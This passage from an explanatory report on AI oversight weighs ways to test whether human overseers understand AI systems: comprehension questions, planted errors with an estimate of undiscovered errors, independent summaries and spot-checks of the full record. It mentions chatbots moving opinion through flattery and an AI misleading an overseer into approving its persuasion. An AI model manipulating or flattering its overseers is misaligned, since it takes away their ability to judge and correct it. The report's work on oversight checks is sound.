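A chatbot's average effect on opinion can also match the polls for the wrong reasons, since flattery might move people in the same direction as good arguments would. And a chatbot with better information than the briefing materials could be marked down for moving people the other way. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls. They also acknowledge that experts had to choose the contents of the briefing materials. The polls estimate an informed verdict using real people who read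 only a selection of the facts.

### Checks on whether an overseer is informed

A regulator could require evidence of what the overseer understood instead of counting the pages they received. The simplest method is to ask the overseer. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people whether they are aware of an AI's influence and, after they have changed, whether they approve of the change. But people may be mistaken about the influence, or may agree just because someone asked. An overseer misled by an AI would probably also approve of having been persuaded.

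Comprehension questions are a better check and have the most evidence behind them. They showed that the FTC's prototype mortgage form was clearer than the existing ones, and they revealed mistakes among trial patients who were satisfied with the explanations they had received. When clinicians combined such checks with discussion, patients' understanding improved. Before approving a model, an overseer could be required to explain its most serious known failure, what evidence would change their mind, and how the model would behave in a case the report does not describe.

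This check is limited because its questions cover only what their author considered important. People who understand a system can still miss its mistakes, as the apartment-pricing experiments showed.

Planting errors is a more direct test of whether an overseer can catch mistakes. An independent examiner adds known errors to a practice copy of the record and counts how many the overseer finds. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* describes a theoretical proposal with a similar emphasis. It would replace the usual requirement that an AI not manipulate the human with a requirement that the human stay vigilant enough to order a shutdown when in danger. The AI would also have to obey the order and avoid actions that would cause a disaster once it stopped.

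Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones remain. If an examiner plants *m* errors, and the overseer finds *c* of them along with *r* real errors, the estimated number of real errors is:

*R* ≈ *r* × *m*/*c*

Suppose the overseer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones. The estimated total is 6 × 20/12 = 10 real errors, so about four are still undiscovered. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the overseer's true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. It also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but a subtle flaw in an argument about catastrophic risk may be much harder to find.

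The experiments on agent logs and maths solutions used a similar method, since the researchers knew which answers were wrong and could measure how many people accepted them. They show that this measurement works over a few minutes with short tasks, but not that regular testing with planted errors would keep a professional overseer alert for months.

To address the problem of selection, several people or AI systems could each summarise the full record without seeing the others' work, and different overseers could decide from different summaries. If the decisions conflict, at least one summary has probably left out or obscured something important. Suppose each summary has a 20% chance of omitting a crucial fact. If the omissions are independent, the chance that three summaries all omit it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three summarisers have the same blind spot, the chance is still 20%.

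The evidence for this check is indirect. Experiments with debating advisers suggest that judges benefit from hearing more than one side, but those advisers were opponents, not independent summarisers. Hewitt and colleagues' findings also suggest caution about having AI systems write the summaries. The six models they tested came from different developers but had strikingly similar effects on people's opinions. Summaries from six companies' models might therefore agree because the models share tendencies, and adding a human summariser could be more useful than adding a seventh model.

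On-demand access to the full record lets an overseer check any summary against it. Having access shows little about what the overseer understood, because people seldom use it, as the experiments with layered privacy notices and summary prospectuses found. Access is more useful to specialists with a particular question, such as Daniel Ho when he checked New York's restaurant grades. An auditor with an AI developer's full record could check whether the summary had left out an unfavorable result. A rule could also require overseers to look up a few randomly chosen claims before signing, which would create a record of the checks they performed instead of the pages they received.
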